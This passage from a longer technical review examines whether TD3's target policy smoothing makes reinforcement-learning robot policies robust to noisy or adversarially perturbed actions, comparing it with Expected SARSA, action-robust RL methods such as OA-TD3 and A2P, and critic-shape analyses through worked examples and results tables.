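SARSA's target is noisy because it depends on the next action the agent happens to take. Expected SARSA instead averages over all the actions the policy might take, weighted by their probabilities. According to *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa* (van Seijen, Van Hasselt and colleagues, 2009), this lowers the variance of the updates and allows faster learning. In a deterministic environment the variance is zero, so the algorithm can replace an old estimate completely with each new target. On cliff walking, Expected SARSA did better than both SARSA and Q-learning at every learning rate they tested. They also noticed that Q-learning's early policies took a detour away from the cliff. Further learning moved the route closer to the edge, so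 the agent's results during training got worse as its policy approached the optimum.

Fujimoto and colleagues describe TD3 as reminiscent of Expected SARSA. Smoothing approximates an average of the same form as Expected SARSA's, although TD3 estimates it from one sampled action, as SARSA does. The noise in SARSA's target comes from the agent's own exploration, so the learned values reflect risks the agent runs. In TD3, the user sets the noise scale σ separately from exploration, and the target can include action errors that the agent never makes.

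### How far from the edge?

A small example shows how smoothing can create a safety margin. In state A, a robot's action sets d, the distance from an edge at which it will walk (not the flag for failure states). The robot immediately receives a reward of 15 − 10d, which is higher closer to the edge. In the next state, B, it takes one more step. The actor's action in B is 0, straight ahead, but the robot falls if its actual movement carries it more than d towards the edge. A fall gives a reward of −100. The example assumes no discounting and a critic that has the correct value for every action in B.

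Without smoothing, the learning target assumes that the robot walks exactly straight ahead in B. The best distance is then 0, with a value of 15. With smoothing, the target evaluates the action ε instead of 0, and the average target for a distance d is

15 − 10d − 100 · P(ε < −d)

where P is the probability that the smoothing noise carries the robot over the edge. At σ = 0.2 and c = 0.5, the values are:

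| Distance d | Chance of a fall in the target | Average target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −35 |
| 0.2 | 15.9% | −2.9 |
| 0.4 | 2.3% | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 9 |

The best distance is 0.5, equal to the noise clip, because no smoothing draw can move the robot further than that. Any extra distance lowers the payoff without preventing a fall.

The clip also limits the margin when the penalty for a fall is much larger. If the penalty is 1,000 instead of 100, the best distance under TD3's target is still 0.5. Without the noise clip it would be about 0.65, because the target would include rare larger slips. The clip matters less when the penalty is small. With a penalty of 20, the best distance is about 0.33, because the higher reward there outweighs the small remaining chance of falling.

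In practice, the critic has to learn these averages from targets that each use a single noise draw. At d = 0.4, about 98% of targets are 11 and the other 2% are −89. If training used a record 230 times, as in the earlier example, only about five of those targets would include a fall, so the estimate could easily be several points off unless the critic generalises from similar records.

The example also assumes that the critic already assigns low values to the movements in B that lead to a fall. Smoothing evaluates the critic at actions such as −0.4 but doesn't correct its values there. Exploration noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 produces a movement of −0.4 or beyond only about three times in 100,000 steps. If the robot has never moved that far towards the edge, the critic may value such actions as if they were safe, and the actor then won't learn to keep its distance.

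### Exact now, noisy later

TD3's critic estimates value as if later actions were noisy but the current action were exact. Smoothing therefore encourages the actor to avoid states where a later mistake would greatly reduce the return, but it doesn't encourage the actor to leave room for error in the current action.

Suppose the edge task had no second step, and the robot fell immediately if its first action took it over the edge. Smoothing would have no effect because there would be no next action to average over. The actor would move towards d = 0, where the slightest disturbance could make the robot fall. The smoothed action value that Nachum and colleagues use would include this risk.

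The same omission matters in the two-step task if real noise disturbs both actions. Suppose each disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the robot falls if it is over the edge after both. The combined disturbance has a standard deviation of about 0.28, so the distance of 0.5 that TD3 selects has a value of about 6.1. The best distance is now about 0.65, with a value of about 7.4.

Treating the current action as exact can also make the policy avoid a state more than it should. Suppose the robot in B can steer away from the edge, losing 10 units of reward per unit of movement. At d = 0.2, a step of 0.3 away from the edge would lose 3 and protect the robot from every possible smoothing draw. But the actor isn't trained to take this step, because without noise in the current action, walking straight ahead is safe and loses nothing. The learning target then adds noise to the straight-ahead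 action and gives the state an average value of −15.9, when steering away would make it worth −3. With the reward of 13 included, choosing d = 0.2 could be worth 10 even with the noise, but the critic values it at −2.9. If the robot had a safe alternative worth 5, the actor would choose that instead.

Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, define the problem that an agent with permanently noisy actions should solve. They look for the policy μ that maximises

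E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], with every action drawn from N(μ(s), σ²)

They show that this is equivalent to finding the ordinary best policy in a modified environment that adds the noise itself. There, an action's reward is its average reward after the noise, and the same noise affects its next state. In the edge example with noise in both steps, this approach would find the wider margin and also steer away from the edge in B. TD3 doesn't solve this problem, because its actor is trained on values that leave out the noise in the current action.

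Training the actor on its exact current actions, without added noise, has an advantage when the finished policy also runs without noise. Shani and colleagues prove that the best policy for normally distributed noise can do worse when the noise becomes smaller. For example, suppose an action earns 10 if it lies between 0.1 and 0.2 or between −0.2 and −0.1, and nothing otherwise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the best action to aim for is 0, because the noisy action lands in one of the two intervals about 30% of the time. Without noise, an action of 0 earns nothing. An actor trained without noise would aim inside one of the intervals instead.

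More generally, if TD3's critic were exact and its actor always chose the action with the highest value, then

E[ Q(s, π(s) + ε) ] ≤ Q(s, π(s))

in every state, since no action is better than π(s). Removing the noise at one step could then never lower the expected return, and by repeating the argument at each later step, neither could removing it altogether. The noise-free return would be at least as high as the critic's estimate. A cautious policy may still earn less than the best noise-free policy, as the edge example shows with 10 instead of 15. And a real actor that follows local slopes on an imperfect critic has no such guarantee.

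### When the environment is already noisy

Whether smoothing improves safety depends on where the disturbances come from and whether the replay buffer already reflects them.

If wind or an unreliable motor disturbs the robot during training, the critic learns the risk without smoothing. Suppose gusts in B push the robot sideways with a standard deviation of 0.2. When it walks at d = 0.2 and chooses to go straight ahead, it falls in about 16% of the records. Because the critic learns the average of its targets, it gives that choice a value of about −15.9, and the value of d = 0.2 in state A becomes −2.9. Smoothing produced the same value in a calm environment, but here it reflects real falls. The actor learns to walk at about 0.49, the best distance under these gusts, which is worth about 9.4.

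Smoothing makes the learned values account for a second disturbance that doesn't exist. The gusts and the smoothing noise together have a standard deviation of about 0.28, so the learned distance rises to about 0.65. The real value of that distance under the gusts alone is about 8.4, a point lower than without smoothing.

Some researchers deliberately add this kind of noise to the training environment. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a comparison with TD3-Noise, which trains TD3 in an environment that adds random noise to every action.

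Smoothing could still improve learning in a noisy environment by reducing errors in the critic, but this would again be protection against false peaks. Random outcomes make value estimates less precise, and falls may be so rare that the buffer contains few examples. The critic's estimates can reflect the environment's randomness without smoothing, so randomness alone is a weak reason to expect smoothing to make the policy safer.

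### When exploration causes the falls

Exploration noise also disturbs the robot during training, but the critic in DDPG or TD3 doesn't include this risk in its value for the policy's action, because the replay buffer stores the action the robot actually took. If the actor chooses 0 in B and exploration changes it to −0.05, a robot at the edge falls, and the buffer records the fall under −0.05. Without smoothing, the learning target for d = 0 therefore stays at 15 even if half of the robot's attempts end in a fall. Q-learning also leaves out the risk of exploratory falls on the cliff, which is a mistake if the aim is to do well while exploring.

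Smoothing includes this risk in the target, much as SARSA does. With the original exploration noise of 0.1 in B, a robot at d = 0 would earn −35 on average during training, while one at d = 0.5 would almost never fall and earn 10. The default smoothing noise is larger than this purpose requires. Under exploration noise of 0.1, the best distance is about 0.27, which earns about 12. Soft actor-critic is closer to Expected SARSA here because its targets use the same random policy that collects the data.

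An implementation could also make the critic's estimates include exploration risk by storing the action the actor chose instead of the noisy one the robot took. Exploration noise would then affect those estimates as wind does, and even the current action would have a safety margin. However, the buffer would no longer record which small variations in action led to better or worse outcomes, and the actor needs that information to improve.

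If the finished policy runs without noise, the margin is no longer useful, and a robot at d = 0.5 earns 10 when it could earn 15. The benefit then lies in training. On a physical robot, every avoided fall may save a repair. Fewer falls can also produce better data. Shani and colleagues argue that an agent that follows the edge of a cliff while exploring is less likely to gather the experience it needs, and they report that accounting for exploration improved results on Atari games and simulated robot tasks. By keeping the agent going for longer, smoothing could improve even a policy that is later tested without noise.

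Planning for noise also has a price, which Shani and colleagues quantify for an agent that takes a random action with probability α and otherwise follows its learned policy. Compared with the best noise-free policy, it loses at most

αL/(1 − γ) + 2(1 − α)γδ/(1 − γ)

Here L is the largest expected loss from taking one random action and acting optimally afterwards, and δ is the largest error in the learned values. The first term is the loss from the noise, and the second is the loss from value errors. The second term shrinks as α grows because the agent relies on its estimates less often.

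At γ = 0.99, the limit is 198δ without noise and about 10L + 178δ with α = 0.1, so the noise lowers the limit only if L is less than about 2δ. Beside the cliff, one random step in four is a fall, so L is just under 30, and the noise helps only if the errors in the learned values exceed about 15. This limit is a worst case, not a prediction, and it applies to an agent that keeps acting randomly. Shani and colleagues prove a similar tradeoff for normally distributed noise. In both cases, the loss from planning for noise can be greatest where a single mistake does the most damage, which is where Fujimoto and colleagues hoped smoothing would help.

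### When the noise appears only after training

Smoothing can help most when the agent trains in an exact simulator and then runs on a machine with imprecise motors. The replay buffer contains no examples of the motors' errors, so an ordinary critic can't learn about them. Smoothing adds an assumption about what those errors will be like.

The edge example shows how well that assumption works if the real noise disturbs only the step in B. Real noise has no clip, so a robot at d = 0.5 can still fall:

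| Standard deviation of real noise | Trained without smoothing (d = 0) | Trained with smoothing (d = 0.5) | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 10 | 15, at d = 0 |
| 0.05 | −35 | 10 | 13.4, at d = 0.15 |
| 0.2 | −35 | 9.4 | 9.4, at d = 0.49 |
| 0.5 | −35 | −5.9 | 2.7, at d = 1.0 |

When the real noise matches the smoothing noise, the policy is nearly optimal. When the real noise is smaller, the policy is more cautious than it needs to be and earns less reward. When the real noise is much larger, the robot falls about 16% of the time because the margin that looked completely safe in training is too small.

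The comparison overstates the benefit of smoothing, because few real policies would sit exactly on the edge. An unsmoothed policy that happened to stay 0.1 from the edge would earn about 11.7 under noise of 0.05, more than the smoothed policy's 10, but about −17 under noise of 0.2.

The smoothing noise has to match the environment's disturbances in how they are correlated over time, as well as in size. TD3 draws new smoothing noise for every target, so the critic's values reflect slips that are independent from one step to the next and partly cancel. Over 25 steps, independent sideways slips of 0.2 typically add up to a displacement of 1, whereas a miscalibrated motor that pulls 0.2 to the same side at every step would move the robot by 5. A margin that suits independent slips could therefore be useless against a constant pull of the same size.

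Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, write a different kind of unseen failure into the learning target. They assume that with probability κ something else takes control of the agent's next action. If it chooses the worst available action, the Q-learning version of their target is

y = r + γ[ (1 − κ) max Q(s′, a′) + κ min Q(s′, a′) ]

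The agent doesn't have to experience such an attack during training, but it needs an estimate of κ and an assumption about what the other controller would do. The method can also model random failures instead of deliberate attacks, and it has a version based on Expected SARSA. TD3's target has the same general structure, with a slightly inaccurate copy of the agent's own policy in control at every later step.

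Klima and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, their method converges to the best values under the assumed failures, and to the ordinary best values as κ approaches zero. TD3 has no comparable robustness guarantee, and its treatment of the current action would make one hard to prove.

The two assumptions can lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose movements in the edge task range from −1 to 1, and an attacker takes over in B with probability 0.01. The attacker can push the robot over the edge from any distance below 1, so the expected loss is 1 at every distance in that range. The best distance is 0, with a value of 14. A robot trained this way would be prepared for a rare attack, but small symmetric disturbances would make it fall half the time. A robot trained with TD3 would keep a margin of 0.5, which would protect it from the small disturbances but not from the attacker.

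### Did the original experiments test the claim?

The experiments of Fujimoto and colleagues can't show whether smoothing makes policies safer in noisy environments. They used the standard robot tasks without changing the environment or the rewards, and switched off exploration noise for evaluation. In these simulators, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and the randomness comes mainly from small differences in the starting position. Hopper and Walker2d have failure states, since a fall ends the episode, but nothing disturbed the policy's actions during the tests.

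Smoothing must therefore have raised the scores in some other way. In the ablation, removing it from full TD3 lowered scores most on Hopper and Walker2d, which would fit the idea that smoothing reduces falls during training and so improves the data. But the paper doesn't report how often the robots fell, so this explanation is as unconfirmed as the one based on false peaks. Testing the safety claim itself would require disturbing the finished policies.

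## Do the policies withstand perturbed actions?

To test whether smoothing itself makes policies more robust, an experimenter would train TD3 with and without smoothing (σ = 0), keeping everything else the same. They would then freeze the trained policies, perturb their actions and compare how much return each version loses.

Neither Fujimoto and colleagues nor any of the action-robustness studies described below ran this test. The TD3 ablation and the SAVO comparison compared training with and without smoothing, but they measured returns without perturbing the actions. The other evidence is indirect because it shows how well smoothed policies cope with perturbations, but not how unsmoothed ones would have.

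### What an isolating test would measure

The test should cover a range of perturbation sizes, from zero to beyond the noise clip of 0.5. The zero-size test provides a baseline, which is needed because smoothing can improve learning. Suppose the smoothed policy earns 4,000 undisturbed and 3,600 under perturbation, while the unsmoothed one earns 3,400 and 3,060. The smoothed policy earns more under perturbation, but both lose 10%, so smoothing has improved the policy without making it less sensitive.

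The test should also count failures. A mean return of 3,600 could come from a robot that earns 3,600 every time, or from one that earns 4,000 in nine episodes out of ten and falls immediately in the tenth. If one version falls in 5% of episodes and the other in 10%, the difference reaches two standard errors after about 220 independent episodes of each.

Episodes from the same trained policy share its weaknesses, so the reliability of a comparison also depends on the number of training runs. In the original experiments, TD3's best returns on Walker2d had a standard deviation of about 540 between runs. If the spread were the same here, the difference between two ten-run averages would have a standard error of about 240, or 6% of a return of 4,000. Halving that error would take 40 runs per version.

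### How much does smoothed TD3 lose?

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* tests standard TD3 under perturbed actions. Training used the original smoothing settings, σ = 0.2 and c = 0.5, with actions scaled to [−1, 1] and at least ten random seeds. In the tests, a perturbation δ changed each component of every action by at most ε, which was 0.15 for Ant and 0.2 for the other tasks.

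Two of the perturbations were random. One drew δ uniformly between −ε and ε, and the other, called "extreme" here, picked either −ε or ε. The remaining two were attacks that chose δ to do as much harm as possible. The greedy attack minimised an ordinary critic's value estimate for the perturbed action. The planned attack used a critic whose value estimates were based on the attack continuing at every later step. Each policy had its own critics for these attacks.

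The table shows TD3's mean returns, with the loss relative to the undisturbed return:

| Task | Undisturbed | Random | Extreme random | Greedy attack | Planned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 | 5,447 (−2%) | 4,656 (−16%) | 3,435 (−38%) | 719 (−87%) |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 | 8,985 (−8%) | 7,661 (−21%) | 5,984 (−39%) | 2,941 (−70%) |
| Hopper | 3,155 | 2,145 (−32%) | 2,134 (−32%) | 1,110 (−65%) | 621 (−80%) |
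| Walker2d | 3,953 | 3,925 (−1%) | 3,581 (−9%) | 1,938 (−51%) | 740 (−81%) |

At ε = 0.2, the extreme random perturbation has a standard deviation of 0.2, the same as the smoothing noise. TD3 still lost between 9% and 32% of its reward on the three tasks where ε was 0.2. These losses don't prove that smoothing failed, since even an optimal policy may get less reward when its actions are perturbed.

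In the original ablation, removing smoothing from full TD3 hurt the score more on Hopper than on any other task. Yet random perturbations hurt the smoothed policy most on Hopper, so a large benefit during learning evidently doesn't guarantee a policy that withstands perturbed actions. The perturbations might have done even more harm without smoothing.

The same paper tests the Walker2d policies at several perturbation sizes:

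| Limit ε | Random | Extreme random | Greedy attack | Planned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,947 | 3,835 | 3,576 | 2,492 |
| 0.2 | 3,925 | 3,581 | 1,938 | 740 |
| 0.3 | 3,764 | 2,356 | 960 | 359 |
| 0.4 | 3,465 | 1,508 | 480 | 95 |

Uniform noise with a limit of 0.4 has a standard deviation of about 0.23, and it reduced TD3's return by 12% from the undisturbed level. Extreme noise with a limit of 0.2 has nearly the same standard deviation and reduced the return by 9%. The typical size of random perturbations therefore seems to matter more than their largest possible size.

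The loss from extreme noise then rises to 40% at ε = 0.3 and 62% at 0.4. This would fit a policy prepared for noise of about 0.2 and little more. But any walking robot loses its balance if the noise is large enough, so an unsmoothed policy might show the same pattern. The paper also gives no failure rates, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from falls and how much from slower walking.

The paper also tests Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which has no target smoothing but samples its actions from a stochastic policy during training. Uniform random perturbations reduced PPO's performance by 18% on Ant, 8% on Hopper and 1% on Walker2d, compared with 2%, 32% and 1% for TD3. TD3 with smoothing was not consistently more robust than PPO, but the algorithms differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of smoothing.

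### Noise in the target and noise in execution

The TD3-Noise baseline keeps smoothing but adds random noise to the actions the agent executes during training. This noise appeared to help on Hopper, where uniform random perturbations reduced TD3-Noise's return by only 3%, from 2,887 to 2,814. On Walker2d, the extreme perturbation barely reduced its return. But on Ant, it lost 11% under uniform perturbations, compared with 2% for standard TD3. On HalfCheetah, its return under extreme perturbation was higher than TD3's, 8,802 against 7,661, but its undisturbed return was also higher, and both methods lost 21%.

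The Hopper result is less certain than it looks. Under uniform perturbation, TD3-Noise earned 2,814 ± 564 and TD3 earned 2,145 ± 561. If these margins are standard errors, as the paper states for its PPO results, the difference between the two scores is smaller than its own standard error.

A full comparison would need TD3 with and without smoothing, each with and without executed noise. TD3 and TD3-Noise cover only the two versions with smoothing. Comparing them suggests that executed noise can sometimes add protection when smoothing is already used, but it can't show whether smoothing itself adds any.

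Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, separate the target from execution more directly, although they perturb actions with an adversary instead of random noise. In their probabilistic formulation, the adversary's action ā replaces the agent's action a with probability α. In their noisy formulation, the agent always executes the mixture

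(1 − α)a + αā

They compare replacing an action to a sudden push, and mixing in another action to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a heavier robot. At α = 0.1, with actions between −1 and 1, mixing can shift an action by at most 0.2. Replacement can shift it by as much as 2, but happens in only one step out of ten on average.

They built both formulations into DDPG by adding a second policy network, π̄, which learns to lower the critic's estimate. With π̄′ as its target network, the learning targets are

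Replacement: y = r + γ[ (1 − α)Q′(s′, π′(s′)) + αQ′(s′, π̄′(s′)) ]

Mixing: y = r + γQ′(s′, (1 − α)π′(s′) + απ̄′(s′))

The two versions also update the actor differently. With mixing, the actor raises the value of the mixed action, so it learns to compensate for the adversary in the current step. With replacement, it raises the value of its own action as if nothing could interfere in the current step, and only the critic accounts for later interference. TD3 updates its actor the same way. This is the right choice for replacement because the agent's intended action has no effect if the adversary takes over, so the agent should choose the action that is best when it keeps control. This reasoning doesn't apply to additive noise, because the effect of the noise depends on the intended action.

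Tessler and colleagues tuned their methods on Hopper, using five seeds per configuration and 100 test episodes for each final policy. They tried values of α between 0.01 and 0.2 and chose 0.1 for both formulations. They then tested the agents on a range of simulated tasks, replacing the agent's action with a random one at varying probabilities. Both formulations achieved higher returns than DDPG on most tasks, with and without the perturbations. The paper shows these results as curves and gives no table of returns.

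The replacement version did worse than DDPG at balancing an inverted pendulum. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit this task, or that a strong adversary makes it impossible to keep the pole balanced during training.

The gains without perturbations suggest that training against an adversary also improved learning, which Tessler and colleagues describe as implicit regularisation. Part of the advantage under perturbation may therefore come from a better policy overall. When trained without exploration noise, the replacement version still outperformed the DDPG baseline, so the adversary's actions seem to have also provided useful exploration.

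In another experiment, Tessler and colleagues kept the adversary in the training updates but let the agent collect data with its own actions. Mixing retained most of its improvement, and executing the mixed actions made the results only slightly more stable. Replacement improved performance only when the adversary also affected the executed actions.

A likely reason for the difference is that exploration gives the critic data on actions close to the agent's own, which include the mixed actions. Replaced actions may lie far away, where the critic has little data unless the agent executes them.

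The mixing experiment shows that small perturbations in the training updates can improve a policy without disturbing data collection, so the hoped-for benefit of smoothing is more plausible. Unlike TD3's smoothing, however, the experiment used an adversary to choose harmful perturbations and included them in the actor's update.

### Average and worst cases

Smoothing averages over nearby actions, whereas a worst-case method gives full weight to the most harmful perturbation it allows, however unlikely that perturbation is to occur by chance.

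Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, use a criterion between these two for tasks with finitely many states and actions. As in the learning target of Klima and colleagues, an adversary has a fixed probability ρ of replacing the agent's action with the worst available one. They prove that an optimal robust policy always exists and can be deterministic. Their algorithm sometimes executes the adversary's action during training, and the number of episodes it needs grows at the same rate as for ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from logarithmic factors.

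A one-component example shows how the criteria differ. Suppose every action is worth 10 except those at least 0.4 from the policy's action on one side, which make the robot fall and are worth −100. Smoothing with σ = 0.2 gives the falls about 2.3% of the weight, so the state's smoothed value is about 7.5. With ρ = 0.1, the replacement criterion gives 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. An adversary that can change the action by at most 0.2 can't cause a fall, so the worst-case value is still 10. With a limit of 0.5, it is −100.

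Smoothing is therefore more cautious than worst-case planning when the danger lies just beyond the adversary's limit, and much less cautious when the danger lies just within that limit. The replacement criterion gives −1 regardless of where the danger lies.

When an action has several components, an adversary can also coordinate its changes to them. Suppose the value falls by 5 times the square of the summed errors in six torques. Independent errors of ±0.2 partly cancel and lower the value by 1.2 on average, the same amount that smoothing subtracts. An adversary can push all six torques by 0.2 in the same direction, which makes the summed error 1.2 and lowers the value by 7.2.

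An adversary can also push in the same direction at every step, like the miscalibrated motor in the previous section. This helps explain why TD3 lost so much more to the planned attack than to random perturbations with the same limit.

A deterministic policy can also be weaker against an adversary. Tessler and colleagues give an example with one state and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. If the adversary's action has weight α = 0.2, an agent that always chooses 1 is guaranteed a reward of only (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36, and no other deterministic choice guarantees more. An agent that chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability is guaranteed an average of 0.64, because the adversary can't know which action the agent will choose. Target smoothing doesn't provide this protection, because TD3's final policy is still deterministic.

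### Training against the worst perturbation

OA-TD3, the main method in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, adds a worst-case critic to TD3. This critic's learning target is

y = r + γ(1 − d) · min Q′ₐ(s′, ã + δ), with the minimum over all δ no larger than ε in any component

Here Q′ₐ is the target network of the worst-case critic, d is the failure flag, and ã still includes smoothing noise. The actor learns to increase a weighted average of the ordinary critic's value for its exact action and the worst-case critic's value for the most harmful perturbation of that action. OA-TD3 therefore trains the policy to withstand perturbations of the current action as well as later ones. If the two critics would push the actor in conflicting directions, a method called gradient surgery removes the conflicting part of each update.

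The table compares the mean returns in three conditions, in this order: undisturbed, under extreme random perturbation and under the planned attack.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 5,548 → 4,656 → 719 | 9,745 → 7,661 → 2,941 | 3,155 → 2,134 → 621 | 3,953 → 3,581 → 740 |
| TD3-Noise | 5,330 → 4,360 → 2,130 | 11,167 → 8,802 → 2,902 | 2,887 → 2,519 → 778 | 3,830 → 3,819 → 1,064 |
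| Adversarial training by Tessler and colleagues | 705 → 411 → 56 | 1,461 → 1,357 → 676 | 2,865 → 2,791 → 806 | 2,616 → 2,467 → 1,070 |
| OA-TD3 | 6,228 → 5,201 → 2,853 | 12,088 → 9,519 → 3,228 | 3,618 → 3,174 → 914 | 4,725 → 4,637 → 1,172 |

OA-TD3 had the highest return in every condition, but much of its advantage came from better undisturbed performance. Under extreme random perturbation, both OA-TD3 and standard TD3 lost 16% of their return on Ant and 21% on HalfCheetah. OA-TD3 lost less than TD3 on Hopper (12% compared with 32%) and Walker2d (2% compared with 9%).

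OA-TD3 did especially well against the greedy attack on Walker2d, losing 15% of its return where TD3 lost 51%. The planned attack still reduced OA-TD3's return by 54% to 75%, depending on the task, and on HalfCheetah OA-TD3 lost a slightly larger share than TD3. The true worst-case return could be even lower, because the attacks use a learned critic to find harmful perturbations and may miss the worst ones.

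Relative losses are also insufficient on their own. The adversarial methods from Tessler and colleagues lost only 7% of their return to extreme perturbation on HalfCheetah, but their starting return of 1,461 was already far below TD3's return under the planned attack. The table reports whichever of their two formulations scored higher in each condition, so the returns for one task may come from two different policies.

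OA-TD3's results depended on gradient surgery as well as the worst-case critic. Without gradient surgery, its return under the greedy attack on Hopper fell from 2,554 to 1,025, slightly below standard TD3's 1,110. The search for harmful perturbations also slows training. On Walker2d, the same number of steps took 5.4 hours instead of 1.9, though OA-TD3 matched TD3's undisturbed performance after about half the steps.

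In a maze experiment, the agent controls a ball by applying forces in two directions and earns a reward of 200 for reaching the goal. TD3's path ran close to a wall, while OA-TD3's kept a safe distance, so TD3's smoothing was not enough to produce a wide margin in this task. One reason could be that touching a wall may only slow the ball, which would lower the critic's values nearby much less than a fatal fall would. The paper shows only one path for each algorithm and includes no unsmoothed version, so smoothing may still have widened the margin somewhat.

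### How strong should the training perturbation be?

Stronger training perturbations can lower ordinary performance. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) tested the mixing formulation with weak (α = 0.01) and strong (α = 0.2) adversaries. The weak adversary left average returns almost unchanged, while the strong one clearly reduced them on Hopper and HalfCheetah. But policies trained with the strong adversary usually lost a smaller share of their return when the simulator's physical settings changed.

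Their method, A2P, adjusts the strength during training instead of fixing it in advance. It adds an adversary to soft actor-critic and mixes the two actions as

(1 − ε)a + εā

where ε now sets the adversary's share and starts at 0.1. At each update, A2P measures the distance between the agent's action and the adversary's action and compares it with a moving average of earlier distances. According to the paper's formula, ε rises when the current distance is below the average and falls when it is above. The accompanying explanation describes the opposite, that the attack should weaken when the two actions are close, so the intended rule isn't entirely clear.

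During training on four tasks with five seeds each, A2P achieved returns close to those of ordinary soft actor-critic, while a fixed-strength adversary reduced returns. The robustness tests changed the robot's mass and friction, not its actions, so they support adaptive training but don't measure resistance to action errors. They also provide no direct evidence about TD3's noise, because soft actor-critic averages over its own random policy.

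The OA-TD3 experiments give some guidance on how strong training perturbations should be for an expected disturbance. On Walker2d, policies trained with perturbation limits between 0.20 and 0.25 generally did best against test perturbations of up to 0.2. Within the tested range, smaller training limits led to better performance under random perturbations, and larger ones to better resistance to attacks.

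### Perturbations inside and beyond the noise clip

Every perturbation in the OA-TD3 tests was smaller than TD3's noise clip of 0.5, so the smoothing noise could have produced any of them during training, but it would almost never have produced some of the most harmful combinations. For example, an attack on a robot with six torques might shift each torque by 0.2 in its worst direction. Smoothing noise moves all six at least that far in those directions in only about one target out of 63,000. For shifts of 0.4, the chance is about one in 7 billion, and a training run of a million steps with 256 targets each has only 256 million targets.

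A policy therefore isn't necessarily protected against every perturbation within the clip limits. The clip limits each component of the noise separately, and a large coordinated shift across components becomes very unlikely well before any component reaches its limit. Even when such a shift occurs, its target has very little weight in the average.

Smoothing never directly evaluates actions perturbed by more than the clip. A policy could still withstand such a perturbation if it had enough margin for other reasons, or if the robot could recover in later steps. The replacement tests by Tessler and colleagues include large changes. If the replacement is uniform between −1 and 1 and the agent's intended action is 0, half of the replacements shift it by more than 0.5. But those tests used DDPG-based agents, and the perturbation tests of smoothed TD3 stop at 0.4.

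## Do the policies withstand perturbed observations, changed dynamics and rare failures?

A faulty sensor harms a deterministic policy only through the actions it leads to. If a robot is in state s but perceives s + δ, it takes the action π(s + δ) instead of π(s). For a small error, the two actions differ by about

J · δ

where J is the rate at which the policy's action changes with the state. An observation perturbation is therefore an action perturbation whose size depends on the policy. If J = 2, a sensor error of 0.05 shifts the action by 0.1, well within the range of TD3's smoothing noise. If J = 20, the same error shifts the action by 1, twice the noise clip.

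Smoothing may teach a policy to leave room for action errors, but nothing in the learning target directly limits J.

### The critic's shape and the policy's sensitivity

Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, derive J from the shape of the critic. Let a*(s) be the action with the highest estimated value in state s. At this action the critic's slope with respect to the action is zero. If the state changes slightly, the slope there is no longer zero, and the best action moves until it is. With one state variable and one action component, this gives

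∂²Q/∂a∂s + (∂²Q/∂a²) · (da*/ds) = 0

and therefore

da*/ds = −(∂²Q/∂a∂s) / (∂²Q/∂a²)

The numerator measures how fast the critic's action slope changes with the state. The denominator is the curvature at the peak. If the numerator never exceeds M in size and the peak always has a downward curvature of at least μ, then

|a*(s) − a*(s′)| ≤ (M/μ) · |s − s′|

The same bound holds when the state and action have several components. M is then the largest factor by which the matrix of mixed derivatives can stretch a vector, and μ is the curvature in the flattest direction.

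If the action slope changes by 25 per unit of state, the best action moves by 0.1 per unit of state when the curvature is 250 and by 1 when it is 25. Flattening a peak can therefore make the policy more sensitive, just as a slight tilt moves the highest point of a nearly level hilltop a long way.

The derivation requires a critic with second derivatives, so Lee and colleagues replaced the usual rectified linear units with SiLU, a smooth alternative. The derivation also requires the critic's value to have a strict peak inside the action limits. They found that standard TD3 critics curved downwards in every action direction in all visited states on Reacher, but in only 14% to 47% of visited states on the other five tasks. They therefore treat the bound as motivation for their method, not as a guarantee.

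### What would smoothing do to this sensitivity?

Lee and colleagues don't test target policy smoothing, so applying their result to it is an inference. Averaging over nearby actions lowers curvature at a sharp peak, as the curvature expansion suggests, but it can also lower M, so the outcome depends on what makes the best action move.

Suppose a value function has a peak of height 10 and width 0.2 at action a = 0, plus a term 25sa that tilts the surface as the state s changes. Near s = 0, the peak's curvature is 250, so the best action moves by 0.1 per unit of state. Averaging over action noise with σ = 0.2 reduces the curvature to about 88 but leaves the tilt unchanged, because positive and negative noise cancel on a straight slope. The best action then moves by about 0.28 per unit of state, nearly three times as much.

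If the peak instead keeps its shape and moves along the action axis as the state changes, averaging lowers M and μ by the same factor. The averaged peak moves at the same rate as the original, so the policy's sensitivity stays the same.

Averaging can also make the policy less sensitive to small changes in the state. Suppose the critic's estimate for an action a is a broad hill, 100 − 5a², with ripples of height 0.5 and wavelength 0.2 that shift as the state changes. The best action follows the crest nearest the hilltop until the next crest becomes higher. At that point, even a tiny change in the state makes the best action jump by 0.2. Averaging with σ = 0.2 removes practically all of the ripple, and the best action stays at 0.

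These calculations average the function that determines the action, as Smoothie does. TD3 trains its actor to maximize the critic's unsmoothed values, so smoothing affects those values only through the values of later states. The bound therefore can't be used to predict whether TD3's noise will make a policy more or less sensitive to observation errors.

### Experiments with a better-shaped critic

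To test their theory, Lee and colleagues developed PAVE, a method that adds three terms to the critic's loss. The first penalises changes in the critic's slope with respect to the action when small noise perturbs the state. The second penalises changes in that slope between consecutive states. The third penalises the critic when its curvature along a randomly chosen direction is not sufficiently negative. The actor's update stays the same.

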